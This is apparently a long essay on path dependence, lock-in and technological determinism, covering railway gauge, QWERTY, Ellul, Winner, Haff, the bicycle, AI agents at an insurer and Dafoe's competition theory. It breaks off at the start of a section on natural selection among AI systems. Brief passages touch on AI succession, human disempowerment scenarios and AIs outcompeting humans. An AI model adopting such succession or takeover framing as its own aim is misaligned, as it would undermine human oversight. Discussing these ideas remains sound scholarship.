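Network effects make a technology more valuable to each user as others adopt it. Complementary investments, such as training or equipment that works with only one technology, make switching expensive. Railway gauge, the distance between the rails, involves both. A new line gains from matching its neighbors, and a company replacing worn-out wheels has to fit them to its existing track. George Stephenson used a gauge of 4 feet 8½ inches because he knew it from coal tramways near Newcastle. As Puffert recounts, a rival team for the Liverpool and Manchester Railway, which opened in 1830, proposed 5 feet 6 inches. Engineers have usually favored a wider gauge than Stephenson's, but more than half of the world's railway routes now use his.

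Expectations can add to a technology's lead. David (1985), in *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY*, notes that a system could win merely because buyers expected it to. MIT Technology Review's *Prophets of Inevitability* (1998) applies the same idea to forecasts, warning that technological trends will probably become inescapable if everyone thinks they are. Someone who persuades investors that a technology is inevitable may therefore help make it so.

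### Arthur's model

Arthur showed how accidents can decide such a contest, even when every buyer chooses sensibly. In his model, two kinds of buyers arrive one at a time, and each kind is equally likely to come next. In this illustration, the first kind values technology A at 10 and technology B at 5, while the second values B at 10 and A at 5. Every earlier adopter of a technology adds 1 to its value for everybody.

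At first, each buyer takes her own favorite. If A gets six adopters ahead, a buyer who prefers B values A at 5 + 6 = 11 plus B's network bonus, and B at only 10 plus that same bonus. She chooses A, as does everyone after her, so A's lead keeps growing. (At a lead of five she is indifferent, and we can assume she keeps to her favorite.) The same happens with B if B gets six ahead.

Until lock-in, each buyer raises or lowers A's lead by one with equal probability. If A's lead is d, its chance of winning the market is (6 + d)/12, which rises from 0% when A trails by six to 100% when it leads by six. The average number of further buyers before lock-in is 36 − d².

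| A's lead | Chance that A takes the market | Average number of buyers until lock-in |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 36 |
| 1 | 58% | 35 |
| 3 | 75% | 27 |
| 5 | 92% | 11 |
| 6 | 100% | 0 |

If a government starts paying 3 to every buyer of A before the first sale, A's chance rises from 50% to 75%, the same increase that a head start of three buyers would give. If it waits until B leads by 26, the payment changes nothing, because a buyer who prefers A is still 18 better off with B even with the payment. It would have to pay more than 21 to win her back and more than 31 to win everybody, and both sums rise by 1 with each further sale of B. Arthur concludes that a small subsidy cannot revive an excluded technology, while a large one can drive out the dominant one, so subsidies are a poor way to keep a balance between the two.

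Early buyers have the most influence and know the least about how the technologies will turn out, which is one half of the Collingridge dilemma in technology policy.

The model is compatible with causal determinism. Arthur defines "small events" as those outside an observer's knowledge, and accepts that someone who knew the exact order of the buyers could predict the winner. An observer who knows only the buyers' preferences and the technologies' merits can predict that one technology will take the whole market, but not which one.

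Lock-in depends on returns that keep increasing as adoption grows. Hydroelectric power has diminishing returns because it gets more expensive as engineers use up the best dam sites. If each adopter makes a technology less attractive to the next, buyers turn to whichever one has fallen behind, and in Arthur's symmetrical model the market ends up evenly divided whatever happened early on. Two technologies can also share a market if the gains from adoption eventually level off.

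### Can foresight prevent a bad outcome?

Neither technology in the example above is better overall, but Arthur also described a case in which the worse one wins. Puffert reproduces the payoffs, which are the same for every buyer. Technology A starts at 10 and gains 1 for every ten adopters, while B starts at 4 and gains 3. B would be better after thirty adoptions, and after ninety it would be worth 31 compared with A's 19. But the first buyer compares 10 with 4 and chooses A, and every later buyer also chooses A.

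The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis objected that people can see such traps coming. A company that owned B could sell it below cost to the first thirty buyers and raise the price later. If nobody does this, they argued, avoiding the outcome may cost more than it is worth, and the outcome is not really a mistake.

Puffert grants that foresight can prevent some bad outcomes but replies that foresight is usually poor when a technology is new. The owner of B needs to know that B will improve three times as fast as A, and engineers may discover this only by building it. He also points out that companies can plan carefully and still produce a path-dependent result, because none of them controls what the others do.

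### The QWERTY keyboard

The best-known dispute concerns the standard typewriter keyboard. David begins with Christopher Sholes, whom he counts as the fifty-second person to invent the typewriter. Sholes rearranged the keys of his machine to stop its typebars from jamming. Remington, an arms manufacturer, began producing the machine in 1873, and the United States had perhaps 5,000 of them at the start of the 1880s. Rival machines with no typebars to jam soon appeared, and some used the "Ideal" keyboard, whose main row held ten letters that could spell over 70% of English words.

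Touch typing arrived late in the 1880s and was adapted to Remington's layout from the start. Offices bought QWERTY machines because trained typists could use them, and typists learned QWERTY because offices had the machines. Manufacturers could change a keyboard cheaply, but typists could not easily change their habits, so the manufacturers adapted to the typists. David dates the lock-in to the mid-1890s and concludes that the industry had settled on "the wrong system". As evidence he cites a US Navy experiment from the 1940s, in which typists retrained on August Dvorak's 1932 keyboard repaid the cost of their training within ten days.

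Liebowitz and Margolis (1990), in *The Fable of the Keys*, found virtually no evidence that QWERTY is inferior to Dvorak. They thought the experiments behind the more dramatic claims were unreliable, and cited ergonomic studies that give Dvorak an advantage of only 2–6%. Puffert also reports an estimate of about 10% from Donald Norman, an authority on ergonomics. Even that advantage may not justify retraining, and Puffert accepts the critics' conclusion that switching would cost more than it is worth.

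The critics have done less to show that QWERTY won on merit. Dvorak's keyboard appeared almost forty years after the lock-in, so a comparison with it cannot explain why QWERTY beat the Ideal keyboard in the 1890s. Liebowitz and Margolis suggested that manufacturers of other keyboards could have trained typists themselves, but Puffert notes that they offered no evidence that any did so at the time. Kay (2013), in *Lock in, Path Dependence, and the Internationalization of QWERTY*, makes a more direct case for merit, arguing that QWERTY and its foreign relatives, such as the French AZERTY, were highly efficient adaptations to their users' needs and the technical problems of their time. Sholes himself kept looking for something better and, according to Smithsonian Magazine, applied for a patent on a different layout in 1889, a year before he died.

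David's claim that QWERTY wastes a great deal of typing time is therefore weak, but his claim that early events helped it win remains plausible. Only the second claim bears on whether QWERTY's win was inevitable, because either of two equally good keyboards can win.

### Technological momentum

No single person or company designed the system of offices, typing schools and manufacturers that kept QWERTY in place. The historian Thomas Hughes studied much larger systems and described how they come to seem to run themselves. In *Networks of Power* (1983) he compared the early electricity supply of Chicago, Berlin and London. Although engineers in Chicago and London worked from the same science, one company came to supply Chicago through a large unified network, while local politics left London with dozens of small utilities using different voltages and frequencies.

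As such a system grows, it acquires specialized engineers, purpose-built machinery, large debts and organizations whose survival depends on it. Hughes called the result "technological momentum". He thought society mostly shapes a system while it is young, and the system does more to shape society once it matures. An engineer who joins a mature electricity network has to work to its voltage and frequency, and may never learn that anybody chose them. The system then appears to develop by its own logic, although earlier decisions set its direction.

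Hughes preferred "momentum" to "autonomy" because a moving body can change course if pushed hard enough. His example was the American car industry, which turned to smaller and cleaner cars after 1970 under pressure from fuel prices, imports and new laws.

How hard it is to leave a path also depends on who is trying, and a state can sometimes change an arrangement that individual users cannot. Well into the twentieth century, British railways carried coal in small, outdated wagons that mostly belonged to collieries and other private owners. Research by Peter Scott, which Puffert cites, suggests that modern wagons under the railways' control would have cut operating costs by about 56%. But a railway would have saved little until a large share of the old wagons had gone, and it could not force the owners to replace them. After the Second World War the state nationalized both the railways and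 the mines, and the small wagons soon disappeared. In Sweden, no driver could safely have switched to the right side of the road alone, but the government switched all of them on one morning in September 1967.

The gas refrigerator could arguably have beaten the electric one. In the late 1920s, American families could buy an electric model or one in which a small gas flame drove the cooling. The gas model had no motor to hum or wear out. MIT Technology Review attributes the electric model's victory to the power industry's influence over consumers. The historian Ruth Schwartz Cowan argued more fully in the 1980s that General Electric and other large companies could spend heavily on developing and advertising electric models, while Servel, the main American maker of gas refrigerators, was much smaller. But the electric model may have won on merit, since gas refrigerators use considerably more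 energy for the same cooling, although gas was often the cheaper fuel. Families would very probably have had refrigerators whichever kind had won.

### The hardware lottery

Path dependence also occurs in AI research. *The Hardware Lottery* (Hooker, 2020) is named for cases in which a research idea succeeds because it suits the available hardware and software, not because it is better than the alternatives. Its main example is the neural network, the kind of program behind nearly all current AI.

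Training a neural network requires many multiplications that can be done at the same time. For decades, however, most computers relied on general-purpose processors (CPUs), which work largely in sequence and spend much of their time moving data to and from memory. Researchers pointed out the need for parallel machines in the early 1980s, but most of the specialized AI computers that companies built were better suited to logic programs, as were LISP and Prolog, the field's main programming languages. Neural networks remained a marginal part of AI research during these years.

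Neural networks recovered thanks to chips that engineers had developed for graphics and video games. These graphics processing units (GPUs) do many simple calculations at once, and researchers began using them for neural networks in the 2000s. In 2012 a team at Google used 16,000 CPU cores to train a network that could recognize cats. A year later, other researchers did the same task with two CPU cores and four GPUs.

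Hooker calls this a fluke. A determinist could answer that somebody would eventually have built parallel chips for some purpose, and that neural networks won despite their bad start. That is a fair answer about whether they would succeed, but the determinist still has to concede that unsuitable hardware could hold back a successful idea for decades.

Neural networks now have the suitable hardware they once lacked. Hooker warned that chips specialized for them would make other ideas harder to test. She reported that a new chip typically took two to three years and $30–80 million to develop, which few companies would spend on an unproven method. Capsule networks, an alternative image-recognition design, ran reasonably well on CPUs but very poorly on GPUs and other specialized chips. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) extends the warning to transformers, the networks behind most language models. If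 manufacturers optimize chips for transformers, researchers may neglect text diffusion, which produces a passage by refining it as a whole instead of adding one word at a time. Nobody yet knows whether text diffusion would be better with the same investment.

### Are language models a detour?

Large language models learn mainly by predicting the next word in enormous amounts of text. Companies have put most of their AI spending into these models, and some prominent researchers think this is a mistake. Sutton, who considers the succession inevitable, told Patel in the same 2025 interview that these models start "in the wrong place". He thinks intelligence is learning from the results of one's own actions in pursuit of a goal, whereas a language model learns what people would write. Sutton argues that if a conversation takes an unexpected turn, the model does not learn from it, and that in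 ordinary use it gets no signal about whether its answer was right.

Sutton's argument is partly about lock-in. In his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*, he argued that methods relying on human knowledge do well at first, but general methods that make better use of growing computing power later outperform them. Patel asked why researchers could not start with a language model and then let it learn from experience. Sutton agreed that this could work in principle, but said in practice people always get "locked into the human knowledge approach". He acknowledged that his psychological explanation for this was speculation.

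Patel defended the language model as a starting point. Because it has learned from human writing, it gets some answers right, and developers can then improve it through trial and error by rewarding those answers. He cited models trained this way that had won gold at the International Math Olympiad. Sutton replied that mathematics is a special case, because a computer can work out the consequences of a mathematical step but has to learn the consequences of an action in the physical world.

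Yann LeCun also regards language models as a detour but recommends a different approach. In *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022) he proposed systems that learn how the world works largely by observing it, for example through video, and then use that knowledge to plan. In support, he has remarked that a teenager can learn to drive in about 20 hours, which he thinks is possible because people already understand how objects move.

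Since Patel's interview, AI systems built on language models have moved from competition problems to research mathematics. This progress supports Patel's view that learning by trial and error can greatly improve a language model, at least where its answers can be checked. It is weaker evidence about Sutton's main concern, learning continually in a world without such clear answers. Developers have also relied on reinforcement learning, Sutton's own field, for much of the recent progress, so text prediction alone does not explain it.

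Lock-in makes the evidence harder to interpret. The leading approach gets most of the money, chips and researchers, so we should expect it to improve faster than its rivals whether or not it is the best route. A fairer test would give the alternatives comparable resources, which no one has done. A language-model system that learned a new job over several months, as an employee does, without engineers retraining it, would be stronger evidence for the leading approach than faster improvement is. If language-model systems still could not do this after years of heavy spending, Sutton's case would be stronger.

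### The route and the destination

Sutton thinks that the present route to advanced AI is wrong but that advanced AI is certain. These views are consistent because his argument for succession assumes that researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works, but does not assume any particular method. If language models fail, he expects researchers to succeed another way.

Chance events that decide which approach AI research locks into affect the odds of human-level AI only if the approaches differ in how likely they are to produce it. Suppose that research is equally likely to lock into either of two approaches. If each has a 90% chance of producing human-level AI within thirty years, the overall chance is 90% whichever approach wins. If the second approach has only a 20% chance, the overall chance falls to 55%. An early push that raises the first approach's chance of winning from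 50% to 75%, as in Arthur's model, then raises the overall chance to 72.5%.

The number of routes to an outcome also depends on how specifically the outcome is described. Many routes may lead to AI that matches humans, but fewer lead to AI that learned from human writing, or to AI that only a handful of companies can afford to train. So someone can accept the arrival claim and still think that early decisions will settle what the AI is like and who controls it.

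Choosing the wrong method could also make the field less likely to reach its goal, if language models disappointed investors and they gave up on AI altogether. Funders lost patience with AI in the 1970s and again in the late 1980s. The money eventually returned both times, though after the second collapse much of it went to previously unfashionable methods.

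## Technology as an autonomous force

Particular people decided to stop funding AI and later to resume. Several twentieth-century thinkers believed such decisions matter less than they seem to, because technical development follows its own requirements and escapes human direction. This view, known as autonomous technology, goes further than lock-in, which concerns a technology that has beaten its rivals, and further than Hughes's momentum, which enough pressure can overcome.

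Chandler, in *Technological or Media Determinism*, points out that a clock can run for a long time without anyone's help but does not select its own goal. Nobody doubts that much technology is autonomous in this weak sense. The dispute is over whether it is also autonomous in the stronger sense that people no longer set its direction.

### Three theses and Bimber's three faces

Writers who call technology autonomous may have any of three theses in mind:

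- The direction thesis: technology sets its own direction. Existing technology largely fixes what comes next, whatever people want.
- The influence thesis: technology shapes society, and does so more than anything else.
- The abdication thesis: people have stopped directing technology, though they could.

The influence thesis can be true without the direction thesis. For example, the US Congress chose to pay for the interstate highways, which then transformed American cities. The direction and abdication theses conflict in their strict forms, because the abdication thesis implies that existing technology does not fix the course of technology for society as a whole, even if most people act as though that course were inevitable.

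In a 1990 article asking whether Karl Marx was a technological determinist, the political scientist Bruce Bimber distinguished three "faces" of technological determinism. In nomological (law-based) accounts, the laws of nature and the current state of technology allow history only one course, so they combine the direction thesis with the influence thesis. In normative accounts, technology appears independent because of people's values. A society that judges everything by efficiency and productivity stops asking political and moral questions about its machines, which is the abdication thesis. In accounts based on unintended consequences, technology has effects that even careful people cannot foresee. This is a modest version of the influence thesis.

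Bimber thought that only the nomological accounts deserved the name "technological determinism". Normative accounts explain events by what people value, which is a social cause. Laws and wars also have unintended consequences, and an outcome that nobody foresaw may still have been avoidable.

It is hard to find anyone who fully holds the nomological view. Dotson (2015), in *Technological Determinism and Permissionless Innovation as Technocratic Governing Mentalities*, doubts that such determinists exist outside the popular media. Even Heilbroner, who saw technology as advancing along a single avenue, warned readers to bear in mind the social and economic meaning of "history" in the phrase "machines make history". The anthropologist Leslie White came closer. In a passage Chandler quotes, White divides culture into three layers, with technology at the bottom, social systems in the middle and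 philosophy on top, and says that technology determines the form of social systems.

Hess (2015), in *Power, Ideology, and Technological Determinism*, criticizes some scholarly work of this kind for explaining historical change by a single cause and for treating technology as coming from outside society, which ignores how society affects technology. Few people would reject the weaker thesis that remains once both faults are corrected, that technology is one important cause of social change among several.

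### Ellul's argument

The French sociologist Jacques Ellul made the best-known case for autonomous technology in a 1954 book that appeared in English as *The Technological Society* in 1964. His subject was "technique", which, as Chandler notes, meant every method developed by reason and having "absolute efficiency", in any area of life. Technique includes machines, but also bookkeeping, advertising, athletic training and public administration. Earlier societies had techniques too, but custom, religion and taste restricted them. A craftsman might keep a slower tool because his father had used it. Ellul thought modern people use calculation to look for the one best method in every field.

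Ellul argued that the choice of the most efficient method is automatic. In his view, once someone has measured two methods and found one better, nobody really decides between them, any more than people decide that four is greater than three. The manager who adopts the better method is only registering a result, and another manager in her place would do the same, so it hardly matters who holds the job.

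Technique grows by what Ellul called self-augmentation. Huge numbers of people make small improvements without any common plan, and each technique makes others possible, as the internal combustion engine led to the car and the submarine. Techniques also create problems that seem to call for more technique. Cars cause congestion, and cities respond with traffic lights and then with computers to time the lights. Ellul's two laws of this growth are that technical progress within a given civilization is irreversible and that it tends to be geometric rather than arithmetic.

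In the last step, means displace ends. Robert Merton, who had counted simultaneous discoveries, wrote the foreword to the English edition. Mars Hill Audio quotes his summary that technique "transforms ends into means", while know-how acquires an ultimate value. For example, a school might introduce examinations to find out what its pupils have learned, and after some years teach mainly what examinations can measure. By then the school has no independent goal by which to judge the examinations.

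Together these steps give the direction thesis a mechanism. Existing techniques make certain improvements possible, and efficiency determines which are adopted, without influence from any outside purpose. But the mechanism depends on people valuing efficiency above everything else, which is why Dotson classes Ellul as a normative determinist and says it is wrong to label him a nomological one.

The claim that the choice is automatic is the weakest step, because a method is efficient only relative to some measure. One loom may produce more cloth per worker and another more cloth per ton of coal. The mill owner has to decide which ratio matters more, and her decision will depend on wages, coal prices and perhaps her views about employment. Dotson quotes the historian Rosalind Williams's remark that we face "market determinism reified in a technological product". On her view, choices that seem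 to be dictated by technology are often driven by profit, and laws and taxes can change what is profitable.

Lock-in raises another difficulty. In Arthur's model, buyers can settle on the worse of two technologies and stay with it, so the more efficient one does not always win. Ellul could reply that staying is the efficient choice once we count the cost of switching. But then which choice is efficient depends on which technology got ahead first, so the search for efficiency no longer explains why history took one direction and not another.

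The law of irreversibility also has apparent exceptions. Until Concorde retired in 2003, airline passengers could cross the Atlantic in about three and a half hours, and for more than twenty years afterwards no airline offered anything as fast. A defender of the law can reasonably say that Concorde burned too much fuel to count as efficient. But if defenders call every abandoned technology inefficient after the fact, no example could count against the law.

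Ellul's account is more convincing as a description of large organizations. A hospital manager who rejects a cheaper procedure with equal results has to justify the decision, while one who accepts it usually does not. This difference pushes many separate decisions the same way, although each manager can still choose otherwise.

### Winner on adaptation and sleepwalking

In *Autonomous Technology* (1977), the American political theorist Langdon Winner took up Ellul's problem of how people could lose control of technology even though they build and run all of it. Part of his answer is the technological imperative, by which he meant that a technology works only if people rearrange its surroundings to suit it. Cars need paved roads, fuel stations, licensing and insurance. A society that wants widespread car use has to supply all of these, and each then becomes a reason to keep using cars.

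Dotson uses the same phrase for the belief that people ought to build whatever they can. He objects that many promising technologies have failed. Those failures refute the prediction that people will build whatever they can, but not the claim that they ought to, since people often fail to do what they should. The objection doesn't refute Winner's imperative either, which applies only to people who want the technology. They must provide what it requires, but they may also decide they don't want it.

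Winner's main addition is reverse adaptation, in which people adjust their ends to fit the available means rather than the reverse. An organization that already has a tool, often a very expensive one, looks for goals that will keep it in use. According to Winner, large technical systems do this by gaining control of their markets, influencing the agencies meant to regulate them, searching for a new mission once the old one is complete, promoting the needs they serve, and finding or inventing a crisis that justifies expansion. For example, a space agency that has landed people on the Moon still has its engineers, launch sites and contractors, and needs another mission to keep using them.

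Reverse adaptation is more precise than Ellul's claim that means displace ends, and easier to check. A historian can look up whether an agency announced its new mission before or after it had the equipment. The evidence will also show which officials lobbied for the mission and which legislators approved it, so reverse adaptation is compatible with a full account of who did what.

In later work, Winner coined the phrase "technological somnambulism" for what he saw as people's tendency to sleepwalk through changes that remake the conditions of their lives. He thought they do this partly because they regard technology as neutral and partly because they believe it develops by itself. People who hold the first belief ask only whether a tool is used well, while those who hold the second do not ask whether to have it at all. Both groups overlook how a technology can restructure everyday life even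 when it works exactly as its makers intended.

The belief that technology is autonomous can therefore help to make itself true. Drawing on the historian Shane Hamilton, Dotson gives the example of "agribusiness", a word its promoters used in the mid-twentieth century to present large-scale industrial farming as the next stage of development. As politicians and the public accepted this picture, farm policy shifted toward corporate subsidies, which made industrial farming more dominant and the picture more believable. Hess warns against explaining such cases by beliefs alone. The doctrine of "permissionless innovation", Dotson's other subject, spread partly because large companies and conservative donors paid for think tanks and influenced the media. People may understand that a technology is open to choice and still lack the power to change it.

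### Can people undo it?

Both Ellul and Winner denied that technology is literally alive. In his later book *The Technological System*, Ellul calls that comparison nothing but a simile, and adds that the whole structure cannot function without trained and responsible people who will not sabotage it or go on strike. The two men differ over what such people could do with the power this gives them.

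Ellul had little faith in political remedies. A party or state that tries to master technique needs experts, propaganda and efficient administration, which are themselves techniques. In an essay reproduced in the International Jacques Ellul Society's *Ellul and Technique*, he writes that particular choices no longer matter much and that people need a global change in their habits or values. But he was not strictly a fatalist. In a foreword for American readers, he wrote that the process could be interrupted by a general war, an intervention by God, or a growing number of people who see the threat and decide to assert their freedom. The New Atlantis' *Confronting the Technological Society* calls it "unjust and superficial" to describe him as a doomsayer, given the message of freedom and hope in his wider work.

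Winner looked for a political answer. He argued that a technology resembles a law because it sets rules for how people will live, often for generations. A society that lets citizens debate its laws should therefore let them debate its major technologies before engineers have finished the design. Winner wanted technologies that nonexperts could understand, that people could later modify, and that created as little dependence as possible. He also proposed experimental Luddism, named after the English workers who broke machines in the 1810s. A community would temporarily disconnect a system to learn what it needed the system for, then redesign the system accordingly.

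Ellul thought technology could change direction only if people themselves changed, whereas Winner thought new institutions might be enough. Winner's remedies suit a town deciding about its buses better than a world economy, because a community that stops using a system on its own may lose business to its neighbors. This does not prove Ellul right, since the obstacle is that the neighbors keep using the system, not that everyone is devoted to efficiency.

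### Haff's technosphere

The geologist Peter Haff reached a similar view by a different route. He treats the world's technology as a single "technosphere", comparable to the atmosphere or the biosphere. It includes power grids, transport, communications, factories and farms, along with governments and other bureaucracies. Humans are parts of it. In *Humans and Technology in the Anthropocene* (2014) Haff proposed six rules for the relation between the parts and the whole:

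- Inaccessibility: large components of the technosphere cannot directly influence their human parts.
- Impotence: most people cannot significantly influence large technological systems.
- Control: a person cannot control a system that has a wider range of behaviors than the person has.
- Reciprocity: a person can interact directly only with systems of about his or her own size.
- Performance: most people must do at least some work that keeps the technosphere running.
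- Provision: the technosphere must provide conditions in which most people can survive and do that work.

Air travel illustrates several of these. A passenger can deal only with a clerk, a screen or a seat, not with the worldwide network of routes. The network also affects her through things of that size, such as a boarding pass. She can complain to the clerk, but that will not move a hub airport. Still, her fare helps pay for the network, which has to keep her alive and reasonably willing to fly again.

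The control rule resembles W. Ross Ashby's law of requisite variety, a principle of cybernetics under which a regulator needs enough different responses to deal with the disturbances it faces. How many it needs depends on the goal. A thermostat with two settings can keep a room warm without controlling every air molecule. Likewise, a person who could not manage everything a data center does might still be able to cut its power.

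The rules also concern individuals. They leave open what a legislature or an alliance of states can do, since such bodies have many more possible behaviors than one person. Haff counts governments as parts of the technosphere, so he could describe a successful government ban as the technosphere regulating itself. His definition rules out any government controlling the technosphere from outside, but it doesn't show whether a ban would work.

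Butler expected machines to treat people well because the machines would need human care. Haff's provision rule rests on a similar dependence, which matters for the succession claim. If AI systems could do all the work that keeps the technosphere running, the performance rule would no longer apply, and neither would the reason for the provision rule.

### The bicycle as a test case

Sociologists of technology have challenged the direction thesis by studying particular inventions in detail. In 1984 Trevor Pinch and Wiebe Bijker published the founding paper of an approach called the social construction of technology, using the bicycle as their main example. The usual history runs in a straight line from the high-wheeled penny-farthing to the low "safety" bicycle, with a chain drive to the rear wheel, that people still ride. Pinch and Bijker thought that this version interprets the past in light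 of the design that eventually won. They examined failed designs alongside successful ones and compared what the same machine meant to different groups of people.

Athletic young men saw the high-wheeler as fast and impressively dangerous, but many women and older men considered it unsafe, and women's long skirts made it even harder to ride. The groups disagreed about whether the machine worked well, and makers responded with different designs, some with smaller front wheels and others with the seat moved back. Pinch and Bijker used the term "interpretative flexibility" for the way one machine could mean different things to different groups. In their account, the safety bicycle took from 1879 to 1898 to settle into a stable form.

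The air-filled tire shows how such disagreements could end. Its makers offered it as a cure for vibration. Sporting cyclists did not mind vibration and thought the tire ugly, and many engineers agreed with them. When riders with air tires began winning races, the cyclists came to see the tire as a way to go faster, which they did care about, and opposition faded. Pinch and Bijker concluded that the technical facts alone had not settled the matter, because the same tire went from an unnecessary accessory to an obvious improvement when its users judged it by speed instead of vibration.

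This is good evidence against the claim that the most efficient method is chosen automatically, since the groups first had to agree on what the bicycle was for. *Social Constructivism for Philosophers of Technology* concludes more generally from such models that innovation does not follow a straight path from theory to application to introduction. The MIT STS Program (1994), describing a collection that includes Bimber's essay, adds that historians who closely study the origins of technologies generally find them to be social products, open to democratic control.

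Defenders of determinism reply that close study can obscure technology's influence. The historian Thomas Misa observed in 1988 that studies of single firms or inventions tend to find choice and accident, while studies of whole economies over long periods tend to find machines driving events. Cyclists argued for nineteen years, and the outcome can look open when only those years are studied. But by 1900 riders in many countries were using similar bicycles, and the air tire was faster regardless of what people thought it meant.

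Scale alone cannot settle the dispute. The large pattern of technological change might be fixed even if every small case is open, just as a ball dropped through a board of pegs reaches the bottom whichever way it bounces. But a determinist needs to identify what causes the pattern, as gravity causes the ball to fall, and a long time span is not a cause. The bicycle study shows that people negotiated over one design, but it cannot show that they could have prevented cheap personal transport altogether.

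Winner (1986) also criticized purely social explanations. In *Do Artifacts Have Politics?*, he agreed that anyone studying a technology should look for the social and economic forces behind it. But taken literally, this advice would imply that technical things do not matter at all, because the people who held power would explain everything important. The pneumatic tire's physical properties mattered to the races, and no agreement among cyclists could have made a solid tire roll as well.

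### A company that adopts AI agents

Suppose an insurance company processes its claims with software from an outside supplier. The supplier adds AI agents, which are programs that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision, and says it will stop maintaining the old version in eighteen months. Two rival insurers already use agents and advertise that they settle simple claims within an hour. The company's directors approve the new version, and a manager tells the staff that there was no choice.

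The direction thesis fits the manager's experience, because the pressure came from outside and she could not have stopped it. But that pressure can be traced to people's decisions. Executives at the supplier chose the eighteen-month deadline, perhaps because maintaining two versions was expensive, and the rivals' directors chose to compete on speed. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) borrows a fitting image from the historian Alex Roland, in which technology opens a door and people decide whether to go through. People who want to go through may also pay others to open the door, as insurers do when they order agents from a supplier.

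The choice was automatic in Ellul's sense only if someone compared the agents with the existing process and found them more efficient. If the directors bought the agents without a trial, mainly because their rivals had, they were imitating, and imitation can spread a bad method as easily as a good one. A company that measured the results and kept the agents even though they cost more and made more errors would be a counterexample to Ellul.

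The influence thesis explains this case better. To use the agents, the company has to turn unwritten habits into explicit instructions, change what its clerks do and decide who answers for mistakes. Winner had this kind of requirement in mind. Reverse adaptation may follow. The agents are good at closing simple claims quickly, so managers may start to define good service as speed and give less attention to complicated claims. The same software could still have different effects under different rules. If the law required a person to review every refusal, the company would need to keep experienced clerks and might use the agents mainly to gather documents.

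People may also push back. Jedlička criticizes two recent scenarios of gradual human disempowerment because the feedback in them only reinforces the risks, so society slides toward catastrophe without meaningful opposition. In the insurance case, clerks might strike, customers might leave after wrongful refusals, or a court might make the company pay for an agent's mistakes. Any of these might slow adoption.

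The abdication thesis holds only if someone had a workable alternative and nobody seriously considered it. If the contract renewed automatically and no director asked what the agents would do, "sleepwalking" is a fair description. If the directors instead examined every option and concluded that they would lose a fifth of their customers by waiting, they were not sleepwalking, even if they chose wrongly. Telling them that technology is a matter of choice would not have helped them. The supplier, the regulator or the insurers acting together might have had better options than the company.

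After we have described the directors, contracts, deadlines and customers, calling the technology "autonomous" can still add the claim that the result would have been much the same with different people in those positions. Evidence could support or refute this claim. If insurers with very different directors all adopted agents within a year, the claim would look strong. If mutual insurers, which their policyholders own, mostly waited, then ownership made a difference.

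Similarly, a traffic jam can travel backward while every car in it moves forward. No driver intends this, and replacing any one driver would change little, so it is useful to describe the jam as a pattern with its own speed. Yet the pattern consists only of drivers braking and accelerating, and a lower speed limit further back can sometimes dissolve it. It does no harm to call this kind of pattern "autonomous".

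Describing technology as an autonomous force becomes misleading when people treat that force as an additional cause, alongside the decisions it summarizes. Chandler calls this reification, or treating an abstraction as if it were a thing. A manager who says technology left no choice, when a supplier had set the deadline, omits that the supplier could have extended it. Technology and Society's *Is the AI “Revolution” the Latest Example of Technological Change Driving History?* (2026) opens with a remark by the historians Gabrielle Hecht and Michael Thad Allen that, even if technology does not drive history, influential people's belief that it does has real consequences. For example, a director who thinks adoption is inevitable has no reason to ask the supplier for more time.

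But belief cannot be the whole explanation, because a director who rejected everything Ellul wrote would still have to compete with two rivals that settle claims within an hour. The political scientist Allan Dafoe has argued that economic and military competition makes technology look autonomous over long periods.

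## Competition as the driving force

Dafoe published his theory in 2015 and called it military-economic adaptationism. Suppose several societies live side by side, and one adopts a technology that makes it richer or stronger in war. The others can refuse it, but some that do will lose trade, land or people to the adopter, and others will give in to avoid such losses. After enough time nearly every surviving society uses the technology, although nobody planned this and most people may have disliked it. Competition could therefore cause the large patterns in history that determinists point to.

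Dafoe later became a director at Google DeepMind. In a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, a career advice organization, he agreed with the saying that technology only opens a door, but added that "it's military–economic competition that forces us through."

In his account, competition works at several levels. An inventor can build whatever she likes in her garage, but she needs money to spread her invention, so it has to survive in the market. A society whose products sell well may still lose a war, or win its wars but ruin the land it lives on. These pressures remove only what harms a society too much, so they leave many small choices open, such as which of two equally good keyboards people use.

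### Japan without guns

Dafoe's main historical case is Japan under the Tokugawa shoguns, who ruled from the early seventeenth century. Japan had firearms when their rule began but largely gave them up. Dafoe says the government gathered the gunmakers in one place and paid them not to make guns, until the skill died out. Historians dispute how complete this was, since Japanese gunsmiths went on making some matchlocks, but Japan certainly fell far behind Europe in weapons. In 1853 the American commodore Matthew Perry arrived with steam-powered warships, demanded that Japan open itself to trade, and promised to come back with more ships. The shogunate fell within fifteen years. The new government set out to learn all it could about Western industry, and in 1905 Japan defeated Russia in a war.

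Japan's rulers had a real choice about guns for about two hundred years, partly because the sea made their country hard to invade, but they did not control how long that choice would last.

The example also shows why Dafoe thinks determinism fits large scales and long periods better than small ones. Suppose the chance that a stronger rival arrives is 1% a year. Over ten years the chance is less than 10%, so a historian who studies that decade will probably find people arguing and choosing, but no rival. Over two hundred years it is about 87%. Dafoe compares scholars of technology to people studying water. One group finds that wind makes ripples, and another finds that stones do. Both would be wrong to dismiss a third group, who claim that the Moon sets the water level but can't yet explain how.

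He reinterprets Thomas Hughes's history of electricity this way. Britain's small local utilities arguably suited British ideas of local democracy, but they eventually cost too much, and the country built a national grid.

Most societies adapt before anyone defeats them, which makes the theory hard to test. Ministers study a neighbor's army to avoid learning from defeat, much as engineers test a wing in a wind tunnel to avoid a crash. But a minister might buy warships out of national pride or after correctly judging a threat, and the purchase looks the same either way, so a critic can attribute it to ideology. Dafoe acknowledges this problem. Japan is a useful case for him because the pressure on it so clearly came from outside.

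The pressure also varies. Dafoe says military competition has declined greatly in modern times. Milner and Solstad, in *Technological Change and the International System*, argue that the structure of the international system affects how strongly states compete, and therefore how willing leaders are to adopt technology faster. If so, countries probably adopt technology more slowly when they feel safer.

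The theory supports the arrival claim less than it seems to, because it is strongest over centuries, while most predictions about AI concern the next few years or decades. A defender can reply that AI would give its first adopters such a large advantage that the process would take much less time than the usual centuries, but that is a further claim about AI that the history of steamships cannot establish.

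### Selection among AI systems

Competition could also act on AI systems themselves. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, starts from three conditions that the biologist Richard Lewontin identified for evolution by natural selection:

- Variation: individuals differ in their traits.
- Retention: later versions resemble earlier ones.
- Differential fitness: some variants spread faster than others.

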